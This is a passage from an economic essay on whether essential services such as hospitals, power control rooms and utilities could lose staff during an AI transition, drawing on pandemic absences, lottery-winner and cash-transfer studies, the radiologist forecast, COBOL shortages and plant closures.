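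Shorter isolation periods let staff return to work sooner. In late December 2021, US health authorities cut the recommended isolation period from ten days to five for members of the general public whose symptoms had gone or were improving. If 3% of a workforce tests positive each week, about 4.3% of staff are away at any time with ten days of isolation, compared with about 2.1% with five. Absence falls even though nobody recovers faster, but some people will return while still infectious and pass the virus to colleagues.

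Grid operators needed to keep the virus out of their control rooms entirely. New York's grid operator housed some of its control-room staff on site for several weeks in spring 2020, away from their families and the public. Nuclear plants could use temporary exemptions from limits on working hours.

In a few places, soldiers worked as extra staff. In January 2022 the British government sent about 200 military personnel, 40 of them medics, to hospitals in London. They could relieve particular wards, but they were few compared with the more than 80,000 staff absent across England.

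### Workers who did not come back

Most absent workers returned within days or weeks, but some left work altogether. *The Impacts of Covid-19 Illnesses on Workers* (Goda and Soltas, 2022) used the Current Population Survey to compare people who had missed a full week of work for health reasons during the pandemic with workers of similar age, education and occupation who had not. A year later, those who had been absent were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work.

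Goda and Soltas estimated that COVID had removed about 500,000 people from the US labour force by June 2022. Some had lasting symptoms, and older workers often retired. A week-long health absence reduced later participation by about as much before the pandemic as during it, so the loss was larger mainly because there were more absences. Some of the people who fell ill may already have been more likely to leave, although the researchers excluded workers with signs of earlier health problems.

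Even this modest effect matters for a service close to its minimum crew. If 20 of 100 control-room operators each missed a week, one or two more than usual would probably be out of the labour force a year later, and their replacements might take two years to train.

Absence also stayed above its pre-pandemic level after the emergency ended. *Enduring Outcomes of COVID-19 Work Absences on the US Labor Market* (Dennett, Soltas and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Americans took 1.15 million week-long health absences a month before the pandemic, 1.79 million during it and 1.29 million between May 2023 and December 2024. The last figure is 12.9% above the first. Absence rose and fell with the amount of coronavirus in wastewater but had no clear link with influenza, which supports the view that COVID caused the extra absences.

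The lasting increase in absence was concentrated in occupations with close physical contact, where the rate was still 12.5% above its earlier level. It had returned to normal in less exposed occupations. Even in close-contact jobs the rate was low, at 7.9 week-long absences per 1,000 workers, up from 7.0. Dennett and colleagues estimated that 133,000 people were still out of the labour force in December 2024 because of COVID. Essential services with many close-contact jobs would therefore enter an AI transition with slightly less spare staff capacity than they had in 2019.

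### How well the analogy holds

The workers in these figures were absent but still had jobs to return to. Many were receiving sick pay, and in 2020 few other employers were hiring. Workers who resigned generally did not qualify for enhanced unemployment benefits. During an AI transition, an operator who expects the control room to be automated in three years, or who no longer needs the wage, has much less reason to come back.

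The pandemic measures also depended on the waves being short. New York's crews recovered within weeks, so the MTA could suspend lines and wait. If the same 21% had resigned, the MTA would have needed to recruit and train about 1,300 people while running a reduced service. A hospital can postpone hip replacements for a month, but if it does so every month, fewer patients get them. Housing staff on site for long periods would probably make them more likely to resign.

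COVID-19 was in some respects a harder test for essential services than an AI transition would be. It took staff away within days, while resignations during an AI transition might build up over years and leave time to train replacements. It also sent more patients to hospitals just as hospital staff fell ill, which an AI transition would not necessarily do. But slow losses are easier to ignore, and each one leaves fewer people to cover for sick colleagues in the next outbreak.

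The subway had a shortage of this slower kind in June 2021. THE CITY reported that it cancelled more than 10,600 trips that month for lack of crews, nearly as many as the roughly 12,000 it cancelled in March 2020. Yet the number of Americans missing a full week of work through illness was at its lowest since the pandemic began. Sickness therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the cancellations, so the return of sick workers would probably not have ended the shortage.

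## Whether people stop working when income no longer depends on it

People could need their wages less if AI makes the economy much richer and households come to live partly on dividends or state payments. How many staff a hospital or power station would then lose depends on how people respond to money they don't have to work for. Economists have measured this response by studying lotteries, cash trials and changes in benefits, but mostly for small groups or small sums.

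### Income and substitution effects

Suppose a grid operator's pay rises from $50 to $60 an hour. An extra shift now pays more, so the operator has more reason to take one. This is the substitution effect. But the operator also earns more from the usual shifts and may prefer to work less, which is the income effect. For a small pay rise, the two combine as follows:

change in hours per extra $1 of hourly pay = substitution effect + (hours worked × change in hours per extra $1 of unearned income)

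The last factor is negative for anyone who works somewhat less when they have more money, so total hours can go up or down. Dividends and unconditional state payments have only the income effect, because they make the operator richer without changing the $50 earned for another hour in the control room.

In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Bharat Chandar expects AI to lower workforce participation in the long run, mainly because people will be rich enough to do without a job, not because they will be unable to find one. Their money would come from capital they own or from the government. Chandar compares them with European aristocrats of the 18th and 19th centuries, who lived on rents from land and had little to gain from an hour's work. Rich people today, by contrast, work more than others, probably because their hourly pay is so high.

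People in Western countries worked about 40% more in the mid-19th century than they do now. Chandar reads this as a sign that the income effect has been somewhat stronger than the substitution effect, although regulation also shortened hours. People mostly cut their hours, and few stopped working altogether. For decades, about 90% of American households with children have had at least one working adult.

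Shorter hours still matter to a service with a minimum crew. If everyone worked a tenth less, a post staffed around the clock would need about 5.5 people instead of 4.9.

Chandar also describes several ways the forecast could fail. AI might never make most households rich enough to live without wages. People might want to work for its own sake, or goods might become so attractive that people keep wanting more money. The outcome also depends on policy. If a government gave everyone $1 million a year, Chandar would bet on fewer people working, but if it paid the money only to people who worked 40 hours a week, a great many would do so.

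The forecast covers about 50 years and holds everything else constant, so it is of little use for predicting the next five. But a government could introduce a large payment much sooner, especially in response to mass unemployment.

### What lottery winners did

Lotteries come closer to an experiment on how unearned income affects work than comparisons of people who have such income with people who don't, because those two groups differ in many other ways. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used US tax records to follow 90,731 people aged 21 to 64 who had won at least $30,000. They compared each year's winners with people who would win in a later year. The two groups' earnings had moved together before the win. In the first full year afterwards, winners' wages were about $3,600, or roughly 10%, lower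 than they would otherwise have been, and they stayed lower for at least five years.

To compare a prize with a regular income, Golosov and colleagues assumed that winners spread the money evenly until age 80 and earned 2.5% interest on what remained. On that assumption, the median win of about $44,000 per adult after tax is worth $1,900 a year. For each extra dollar of yearly unearned income, household earnings fell by 52 cents and the tax on those earnings fell by 11 cents, so the household could still spend about 58 cents more.

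| Household income before the win | Fall in yearly earnings per extra dollar of unearned income | Fall in winners' employment per $100,000 won |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 31 cents | 5.2 points |
| Second quarter | 52 cents | 4.4 points |
| Third quarter | 59 cents | 3.5 points |
| Highest quarter | 67 cents | 2.3 points |

Richer households gave up more earnings per dollar won, but poorer winners were more than twice as likely to stop working. If the same pattern held for a universal payment, a hospital might lose some care assistants, while its doctors stayed but worked fewer hours. The hospital could advertise for new care assistants, whose training is fairly short, but it would have more trouble replacing the doctors' hours.

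### Why the Swedish estimates are lower

Swedish lottery winners cut back on work less. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 200,000 lottery players of working age. They compared people only within groups where chance alone decided the size of the prize. One group was made up of 1,509 savers who had each won a single prize in the same December 1990 draw.

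Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of one million kronor (about $140,000) reduced earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average. American winners' yearly earnings fell by 2.3% of the prize, about twice as much.

Other ways of expressing the results make the gap look much wider. Cesarini and colleagues estimated that a winner earns 17 cents less over a lifetime for each dollar won at age 20, but only 4 cents less for each dollar won at age 60, largely because few working years remain. These are lifetime figures after tax, whereas the American 52 cents is a yearly response before tax.

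For a payment of $12,000 a year for life, the estimated fall in earnings depends heavily on the measure used. At roughly 50 cents per dollar received, household earnings would fall by $6,000 a year. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote estimated a response of about 11 cents in an older study of Massachusetts lottery players, which would mean a fall of $1,320. The Swedish lifetime figures imply a fall of between $480 and $2,040, but they average the loss over a period that includes retirement, when people have no wages to lose.

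A fairer comparison converts the annual payment to a lump sum. On the American study's assumptions, $12,000 a year until age 80 is worth about $295,000 to a 44-year-old. At the Swedish response of 1.1% of the lump sum, the recipient's earnings would fall by about $3,200 a year. The spouse's response adds 23%, for a total of roughly $4,000. The gap between the two countries is then much smaller than the one between $6,000 and $1,320.

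Golosov and colleagues argue that the Massachusetts figure is low because earlier American studies understated the fall in winners' earnings and overstated how much richer they had become. The American results agree when measured the same way. The Swedish response is still smaller on a comparable measure, and the researchers warn against using one country's estimate for another. Taxes, pensions and employers' willingness to offer shorter hours may all contribute to the difference.

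Any such calculation is rough, because how much winners cut their earnings depends on the size of the prize. American lottery winners of less than $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 per $100 won. Winners of more than $1 million cut theirs by less than $1 per $100, partly because earnings cannot fall below zero.

### Cash trials and pandemic benefits

A monthly payment resembles a state income more closely than a lottery prize does. OpenResearch, an American research organisation, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month. In the first results, published in 2024, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that the larger payment reduced recipients' other income by about $1,500 a year, or 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group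 and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the workforce.

A German trial found even less effect. The association Mein Grundeinkommen paid more than 100 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years, and they went on working about 40 hours a week on average. With so few recipients, the trial could easily have missed a small reduction in hours.

People in both trials knew that the money would stop. Three years at $1,000 a month comes to $36,000, whereas the same monthly payment for life is worth $295,000 to a 44-year-old. A young nurse who gave up a career because of the payments would need another job soon after they ended. The trials are therefore better evidence about temporary support than about a permanent income, which might have a larger effect. They also recruited mainly young adults, so they provide little evidence about staff close to retirement.

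For about four months in 2020, during the pandemic, the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, so many recipients received more than their old wage. It later paid a supplement of $300 a week. Unlike a universal payment, these benefits stopped when people took a job, so they reduced the reward for working as well as making recipients richer.

In mid-2021 about half of US states ended the extra pandemic unemployment benefits early. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues followed people who had been unemployed and on benefits that April. Ending the programmes reduced the share receiving benefits by 35 percentage points but raised the share in work by only 4.4 points. Most of those who lost benefits did not quickly start a job, so the benefits had probably kept only a minority of them from working. However, these people were already unemployed, so the result does not show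 how many nurses would resign if they could keep an income after leaving.

### From a few recipients to everyone

Golosov and colleagues studied lottery winners because a win changes one household's wealth without affecting the rest of the economy. When a winner resigns, the employer can usually hire someone else at the going wage. If every worker in the region received the same payment, many employers would be short of staff at once and would have to raise wages to compete for those still willing to work. The higher pay would persuade some people to stay.

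The Swedish results suggest that a general rise in wages might do little to restore the hours lost to a universal payment. In Cesarini and colleagues' model, a 10% pay rise increases hours by about 1% if something else cancels out the gain in income. Otherwise, hours hardly change, because the income effect offsets the substitution effect.

A single hospital could still attract nurses by paying more than its neighbours, but the neighbours would lose those nurses. Extra pay for unpopular shifts would probably increase total hours worked by more, since workers have to take those shifts to receive it.

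Funding the payment with a tax on wages would discourage work further, because people would keep less of what they earn from an extra shift. A tax on the profits from AI might avoid this. Displacement by AI could make staffing easier by leaving more people looking for jobs, although few of them would hold the right licence.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades, which provides a rare test on a whole population. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment, although part-time work increased. They suggested that residents' extra spending created jobs, which may have offset any reduction in work caused by the extra income. This is reassuring about small payments, but the dividend was too small to live on, so almost everyone still needed wages. Extra consumer spending also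 would not supply a power station with more operators.

Even an ordinary income effect could leave a small crew short-staffed. Suppose each of the 12 operators in the earlier control-room example receives $12,000 a year for life and responds like the richest quarter of American lottery winners. Employment would fall by about 7 percentage points, so the control room would probably lose one operator. With 5% absence, the chance of being short-staffed in a given week would rise from 2% to 10%. The risk would rise further if the remaining 11 refused some overtime.

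### Night shifts, unpleasant work and staff near retirement

People with more money might first give up the work they like least. Golosov and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this among lottery winners who kept working. An extra $10,000 a year of unearned income did not change how often these winners switched jobs. But it raised their chance of moving to an employer with lower average pay by 2.2 percentage points, a relative increase of about a tenth, and reduced moves to better-paying employers by almost as much. The researchers suggest that winners accepted lower pay in return for better conditions.

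By that reasoning, a sewage works or a hospital's night rota would lose staff before a daytime clinic did. Many of the workers who left might stay in the labour force, or even in the same profession. A nurse who moved from nights in intensive care to a school would still count as an employed nurse in national statistics, but the intensive care unit would have a vacancy.

Swedish lottery winners, by contrast, were no more likely than others to change employer, industry or occupation, and mostly cut their hours instead. The American measure is also indirect, because an employer's average pay is a poor guide to its working conditions. For example, a low-paying care home may offer worse shifts than a high-paying hospital.

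There is little evidence on how the response differs by occupation. The American tax forms show who employed a lottery winner and what the winner earned, but not whether they worked nights or held an operator's licence. Cash trials with a thousand recipients include too few people in any one essential job to measure the effect there. Nurses and firefighters may be less likely than most people to leave because they value their work more, or they may be more likely to leave because of the strain. An average across all occupations can't show which is true.

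The evidence on age is better. Among lottery winners aged 62 to 64, each extra $100,000 raised the share who stopped earning for at least a year by about 5 percentage points, from around 43% without the money. The effect was similar for exits lasting at least five years. Many of those who stopped were therefore unlikely to return soon.

Younger workers also respond, however. Golosov and colleagues found that a dollar of yearly unearned income reduced earnings by similar amounts for lottery winners aged 30 to 46 and those aged 47 to 64. Older staff may be no more sensitive to a monthly payment, but they are closer to being able to leave for good. Employers would also want them to train their replacements.

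### Older Americans and the stock market

Rising share prices may already have led some older Americans to stop working. The labor force participation rate of Americans aged 55 and over fell from 37.9% in December 2025 to 36.9% in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026). Inland News Today's *Fewer older Americans are working* (2026) quoted an August note in which Bank of America economists wrote that participation was "collapsing among older workers". They thought the strong stock market was partly to blame.

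More than half of that one-point fall seems to come from new population estimates rather than people leaving work. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics used these estimates to recalculate January's household survey figures, according to *The Employment Situation — February 2026* (2026). The January participation rate for people aged 55 and over, first published as 37.9%, became 37.3%, the figure given in YCharts' *US Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026). The new estimates included more women aged 65 and over, few of whom work. Across all ages, the change lowered the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points.

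On the new basis, the rate fell by only 0.4 points between January and July. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it had recovered to 37.2% by October, almost the same as in January. Monthly survey figures also vary by chance. The 2026 data alone are therefore weak evidence of a wave of early retirement.

Bank of America's case rests partly on a longer decline, from 40.3% in February 2020. Its economist Aditya Bhave pointed to a rise of more than 35% over two years in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He also said that no single cause could explain the whole decline, according to *股市赚够就退休* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. The average balance in 401(k) accounts, which are employer-based retirement accounts in the US, had risen 15% in a year to $124,250.

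In the lottery results, each $100,000 raised the chance of stopping work by 5 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. A 15% rise to that balance is a gain of about $16,000, including any new contributions. At the lottery rate, that would lead fewer than one in 100 people aged 62 to 64 to stop work. Someone whose shares had grown by 35% to $1 million would have gained about $260,000, enough to raise the chance of leaving by 13 points. The stock market could therefore have a large effect on whether well-paid staff with large savings keep working, but little effect on the average worker.

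Ageing is the main rival explanation. The average age of the group aged 55 and over is rising as the baby boomers grow older. Suppose 65% of people aged 55 to 64 work or look for work, compared with 19% of those 65 and over. If the younger people shrink from 40% to 38% of the group, the group's participation rate falls by almost one percentage point, even though nobody has changed their plans.

Figures for narrower age groups support this explanation. Andrew Biggs of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told reporters that participation among people aged 55 to 64 "really hasn't declined". *Where are the Elderly Workers?* (2025), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, found that this group's rate rose by about 1.3 points between 2017 and 2023, while the rate for everyone aged 55 and over fell by 1.4. Falling survey response rates add further doubt, since people who respond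 may differ from those who do not, as Money Talks News' *Fewer Older Americans Are Working. Here’s One Likely Reason* (2026) noted.

Bank of America's economists have since written, in a November note, that the labour force was "close to stalling out" as the boomers retire (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘The labor force is close to stalling out’*). The working-age population grew by only about 0.4% a year between 2010 and 2025, and the UN projects half that rate for the next 25 years. Essential employers would therefore have fewer young people to recruit even if share prices fell.

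Stock market gains may explain some early retirements, judging by retirees' own accounts. In a 2026 survey by the insurer Allianz Life, 42% of retired Americans said they had left work earlier than planned. About a fifth of these early leavers, or roughly 9% of all the retirees, gave positive financial reasons, including good returns on shares. More of them (30%) cited their health, and 21% had unexpectedly lost their job.

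## What workers and students do when they expect a job to disappear

A grid operator who still needs a wage may leave anyway if the job looks unlikely to last, and a student may decide not to train for it. The student has to pay for training now and will earn the higher wage only if the job still exists later, while the operator has already paid and earns that wage for as long as the job lasts. Given the same forecast, students could therefore stop enrolling years before operators leave.

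### What a qualification is worth

Suppose a qualification raises pay by a fixed amount each year until the occupation disappears. Its value today is roughly:

value of the qualification = yearly pay premium ÷ (interest rate + obsolescence risk)

The formula includes interest because money that arrives later is worth less today. Obsolescence risk also lowers the value of future premiums, because each year's premium is less likely to arrive than the last. At 5% interest, a qualification with a yearly premium of $25,000 is worth $500,000 if there is no risk of obsolescence and $100,000 if the risk is 20% a year.

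If fees and lost wages during training come to $150,000, the course pays off only if the student thinks the risk of the job disappearing is below about 12% a year. A student who believes the risk is 20% won't enroll, even if the true risk is zero. Employers would have to raise the premium from $25,000 to at least $37,500 to make the course worthwhile for that student.

The formula assumes that the premium starts at once and could last forever. Limiting it to a 40-year career lowers the no-risk value to about $430,000 and barely changes the value at a 20% risk. The length of training matters much more, because the occupation could disappear before the training ends. If the premium starts only after six years, the qualification is worth about $370,000 with no risk but less than $30,000 at a 20% risk. Fear of automation should therefore hurt recruitment of specialist doctors more than that of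 care assistants, whose training is short.

### The forecast about radiologists

Radiology, the medical specialty of interpreting X-rays and other scans, has been a well-known test of this. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped start the current AI boom, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. He conceded that it might take ten, but said there were already plenty of radiologists, according to The New Republic.

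Price calls the advice premature, and ten years after it was given, American hospitals were short of radiologists. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports 7,469 advertised jobs in May 2026, a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. Caseloads had grown by 25% since 2018, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

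Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant image analysis alone. Even a correct forecast about image analysis would have been a poor guide to how many radiologists hospitals would need.

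### Whether radiology training shrank

American hospitals ignored the advice and increased the number of radiology residencies, the training posts for new doctors, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The number of practising radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, only slightly faster than the population grew. The shortage therefore seems to result more from the growth in scanning than from students avoiding radiology for fear that the job would disappear.

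American students also didn't abandon radiology straight after the forecast. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* that competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018. Interest then rose and fell, according to figures from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. In 2020 there were 64 places for every 100 applicants, and 35 places went unfilled. By 2023 there were 50 places for every 100 applicants, and all were filled.

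Interest in radiology has since fallen again. Applicants for 2026 were 15.5% below the 2023 peak, while applicants across all specialties were down by only about 2%. That gap could reflect fear of AI, which had advanced a great deal by then. But in the latest year radiology lost a smaller share of its applicants than medicine as a whole (3.8% against 6%), which would be surprising if fear were growing.

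Radiology programmes offered a record 1,478 diagnostic and interventional places in March 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). The Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR) had expected about 160 applicants for every 100 diagnostic places. When applicants outnumber places like this, fear about the job's future reduces the number of applicants before it reduces the number of trainees. A course for water-treatment operators may have no surplus of applicants, so the same loss of interest would leave places empty.

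Weak evidence from other countries points more towards students avoiding radiology out of fear of AI. AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* reports a survey of students at all 17 Canadian medical schools, in which one-sixth of respondents said they would have put radiology first but had ruled it out because of AI. That share is suspiciously large, since fewer than 5% of applicants in Canada's residency match put radiology first even in 2010. The survey probably attracted students with an unusual interest in the subject.

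The share of Canadian applicants who put radiology first fell from 4.5% in 2010 to 3.1% in 2020, though the total number of applicants did not change. Heavier workloads and lower fees may also have put students off. In France, radiology fell from the most attractive specialty in 2012 to seventh in 2017, according to *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology*. Hinton made his forecast only near the end of that period, so it can't explain the whole fall.

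The greater danger was that hospitals might have believed him and stopped recruiting trainees. At about 1,100 trainees a year, a five-year halt would have meant around 5,500 fewer future radiologists, equal to 14% of the number practising in 2022. Reopening the programmes would not have helped quickly, because a radiology residency often takes five or six years.

### A push towards hands-on work

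Students compare occupations with each other, so fear of AI could also bring essential services more recruits. Take a student choosing between accountancy, with a premium of $30,000, and nursing, with a premium of $20,000. At 5% interest and no risk, accountancy is worth $600,000 and nursing $400,000. If the student thinks accountancy has a 20% yearly risk and nursing 2%, accountancy falls to $120,000 and nursing only to about $286,000. (The figures are invented, but the order would reverse for many similar ones.)

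Interventional radiologists carry out procedures on patients, while diagnostic radiologists mainly read scans. According to APDR's figures, applicants for the joint interventional and diagnostic programmes rose by 14%, from 449 in 2023 to 512 for 2026, while applicants for diagnostic radiology fell by 15.5%. This shift is consistent with students expecting AI to read the scans, but the interventional numbers are small and fell by 6.6% in the last year.

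It is unclear whether students are making a similar move into nursing, teaching and the skilled trades. Rising enrolment would not prove this, because people also go back to college when employers stop hiring graduates. A better test would compare enrolment, within the same college and year, between courses that lead to occupations more and less exposed to AI. Even if applications did surge, they would add staff only if the courses had enough teachers and placements for the extra students, and only after those students finished training.

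### The COBOL programmers

Few students learn COBOL, and Price treats the 2020 shortage of programmers as a warning about what happens when training stops too early. Reporting from that year supports part of this account. GBH's *COBOL Cowboys Aim To Rescue Sluggish State Unemployment Systems* (2020) reported that in April 2020 more COBOL programmers were retired than working in IT departments. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers, and Connecticut and Kansas were also recruiting. Bill Hinshaw, a 78-year-old in Texas, ran a group of 350 veterans organisations could call in an emergency.

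Delays hurt unemployment claimants in the states that still used COBOL. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compares these states with the 22 that had replaced it. The share of claims delayed by more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states, and spending on credit and debit cards fell by 2.8 points more. Navarrete estimates that the old systems cost the country at least $40 billion in output during 2020.

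It is much less certain how much of this damage came from a lack of programmers. Navarrete writes that there were too few, but the estimates cover everything wrong with the old systems, including clumsy websites and code so tangled that any rule change was slow. Wisconsin's system had 8.6 million lines of such code. The state also needed more people who were not programmers, and its unit for claims that the computer had rejected grew from 16 staff to 140.

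New Jersey filled its COBOL staffing gap within weeks. By April 22, about 3,000 people had applied to help with the surge in claims, and officials told reporters that the state had enough COBOL staff. Some COBOL specialists thought the real problem was the ageing computers, and Hinshaw said the language is not hard to learn.

So a skill can remain essential for decades after students have stopped learning it. Price has weaker evidence that a shortage of workers, more than old machines, delayed the payments. A power station would have had more trouble filling the same gap, because retired reactor operators, unlike retired programmers, need a licence before they can start work.

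### Who leaves before a workplace closes

People already in a job have less reason to act on a forecast. Suppose an operator earns $25,000 a year more than any other employer would pay and expects the job to end in two years. Staying is worth $50,000 more than leaving, so the forecast alone is no reason to resign. Leaving now may make more sense if a good job is open elsewhere and may be gone in two years, when the operator's colleagues will be looking too.

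The best evidence on what workers do when they expect to lose their jobs comes from factory closures. In *Labor Turnover before Plant Closure*, Schwerdt (2008) used Austrian social security records to follow workers in plants that closed between 1985 and 1988. The number of employees in these plants fell by 57%, from 28,296 a year before closing to 12,126 just before closing.

Better-paid workers tended to leave early. Schwerdt compared workers by what they had earned three years before the closure, and the average for those still at the firm fell by about 2.5% in the final year. Early leavers were also more likely to be men, manual workers and people with long experience. Austrian law may explain why more of them were manual workers, because employers could dismiss manual workers with two weeks' notice or less but had to give office staff between six weeks and five months.

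The records do not separate workers who quit from those their employer dismissed, but their employment afterwards gives some clues. Of those who left in the last quarter before closure, 44% had no job in the following quarter, compared with 59% of those who stayed to the end. However, 35% of the early leavers had taken a job at lower pay, compared with 18% of the stayers. Many early leavers seem to have accepted a pay cut to avoid being out of work. Schwerdt concludes that the evidence fits workers "leaving the sinking ship" better than managers dismissing their weakest staff, though both probably happened.

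An earlier study that Schwerdt summarises suggests why this is awkward for employers. Pfann and Hamermesh examined personnel records from Fokker, an aircraft maker, up to its bankruptcy. The company was less likely to dismiss more educated workers, but they were more likely to quit. Workers aged 35 to 50 and those with long service were the most likely to stay. In an account published by Workforce, a manager at a high-tech factory due to close in a year worries about losing engineers and technicians, whom the plant needed until it shut. Some employers offer such staff a retention payment for staying until a set date.

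Workers do not always rush to leave before their jobs disappear. In *Plant-level Employment Development before Collective Displacements*, Fackler, Müller and Stegmaier (2018) found that German plants that closed without going bankrupt shrank over a long period, with no increase in worker turnover. They interpret this as a deliberate, controlled run-down. Before bankruptcies, the decline was much shorter and turnover rose. If the same holds for automation, a utility that plans it years ahead might retain its workers better than one that introduces it without warning.

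The comparison with a control room is imperfect and could understate or overstate the staffing problem. A factory can make fewer goods as its staff leave, but a power station needs its whole crew until the machine takes over. If the control room in the earlier example lost 57% of its 12 operators, five would be left to do the work of ten. But the Austrian machinists could do the same work at another plant. If every utility automated its control rooms at once, operators would have nowhere else to use their licences, and many might stay to the end because nothing else paid as well. Electricians and maintenance engineers would be more likely to leave early because they can use their skills in any industry.

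The Austrian figures also cannot show exactly what workers knew. Schwerdt had no announcement dates and inferred each closure from the disappearance of the employer's number, so some people may have left without knowing that the plant was about to shut.

### Older workers in jobs exposed to AI

Workers near retirement could respond to AI by stopping work. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, a brief from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, which interviews many people twice, a year apart. Sanzenbacher counted how many employees aged 55 and over had stopped working by the second interview. The sample ran from 2014 to 2025, excluding the worst of the pandemic. Each occupation had a score from 0 to 100 for how well AI can perform its tasks.

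Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, older workers in jobs more exposed to AI were less likely than others to stop working. After adjusting for education, pay and other differences, workers with an exposure score 18 points higher were 0.55 percentage points less likely to leave work in a given year. That gap has since shrunk by 0.50 points, to almost nothing. The predicted effect is largest in office and computing jobs.

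| Occupation, workers aged 55 and over | Stop working within a year, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Maintenance and repair | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

Sanzenbacher found a statistically significant rise only in moves into unemployment, meaning these people were still looking for work. This suggests displacement, because workers who had lost faith in a career or no longer cared to learn new tools would more probably retire, and the estimated change in retirement was close to zero (0.02 points).

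The result does not rule out lost motivation, though. The estimated rise in people leaving the labour force equalled the rise in unemployment, at 0.28 points, but was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The exposure score also measures what AI can do, not what workers expect it to do. A maintenance mechanic in a job with a low score may still expect to be replaced by robots, and a programmer may dismiss AI as hype. Sanzenbacher points out that cuts in government research spending may also have hit exposed jobs harder.

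Some older people leave work because of AI without fearing for their jobs. *More tech workers are retiring early* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a 60-year-old programme manager who retired from the software company GitHub in March. She said she could have learned to use AI and was not afraid of being replaced, but that "it offends me". Retirement advisers told Rogelberg that they had seen more cases like this, but their accounts don't measure how common such cases are.

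Personal computers may have had a similar effect. Sanzenbacher cites research suggesting that pressure to use them led some workers to retire early, and an older study in which frequent users kept working longer. A hospital that introduces AI tools could lose some experienced nurses who would rather leave than use them, while others stay longer because the tools make their work easier.

### Whether people work less carefully

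Staff who expect to lose their jobs may also keep coming to work but do it badly. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) described research in which workers threatened with layoffs broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work. In one experiment, people under such a threat also knew the safety rules less well. But when staff thought their jobs might survive after all, some put in extra hours and effort.

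That evidence concerns layoffs, which are usually closer and more definite than automation. An operator who thinks the control room has five years left may behave normally for the first four. But the research suggests a problem that attendance records would not show. A control room with both of its licensed operators present can still be less safe than it was if they have stopped checking each other's work.

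## When essential employers are outbid or run out of money

Staff who need their wages and expect their jobs to last may still leave if another employer pays much more or their own stops paying. AI could cause both problems in the same city in the same year. Building AI infrastructure already raises demand for electricians and line workers, and a wave of layoffs would reduce the tax revenue that pays firefighters.

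### The cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why services such as health care and live music keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect now called the cost disease. Suppose a factory worker and a care assistant both earn $20 an hour. New machines double the factory worker's output from ten parts an hour to 20, and the factory eventually doubles pay to $40. Labour still costs $2 a part. The care assistant takes as long as before to wash and dress a patient, but the care home must now pay close to $40 too or lose staff to the factory, so its labour cost per patient nearly doubles.

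The country can still afford the care, because it now makes more parts with the same labour, but it is difficult to get the money to the care home in time. A regulated utility usually has to ask a state commission before it can raise its prices, and a fire service has to wait for the next budget or pay agreement. If pay elsewhere rises by 10% a year while a public pay scale stays fixed for three years, staff will then earn 25% less than they could in other jobs.

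In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises pay outside the cognitive occupations by about a third. To match that, an employer that spends 60% of its budget on such workers would need 20% more revenue, while one that spends 15% would need 5% more. Care homes and fire brigades would therefore struggle more than power companies, which spend much of their money on fuel and equipment. A hospital would offset some of the increase with savings on office staff, whose pay falls in that scenario, but a fire brigade employs few of them.

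The process Baumol described takes decades. A building boom can raise pay much faster because the new employers want to hire workers who already have jobs elsewhere.

### Competition for electricians and line workers

The consultancy Deloitte compared job advertisements from data centre developers and power companies in 39 occupations that both need, including engineers, technicians, plant operators and the workers who build and repair power lines. Between 2023 and 2025, data centres' advertisements for these jobs rose by 64% and power companies' by 20%, compared with 4% across the economy. More than a third of the new advertisements were aimed at the same workers.

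Some of the increases were in jobs that a utility would find very hard to refill. Data centres advertised 56% more posts for power plant operators, who help run their on-site power equipment. Power companies advertised nearly ten times as many posts for nuclear operators, but a tenfold rise could mean an increase from 20 advertisements to 200. Advertisements also measure plans to hire rather than departures, so a power company that is building new plants will advertise more even if nobody leaves.

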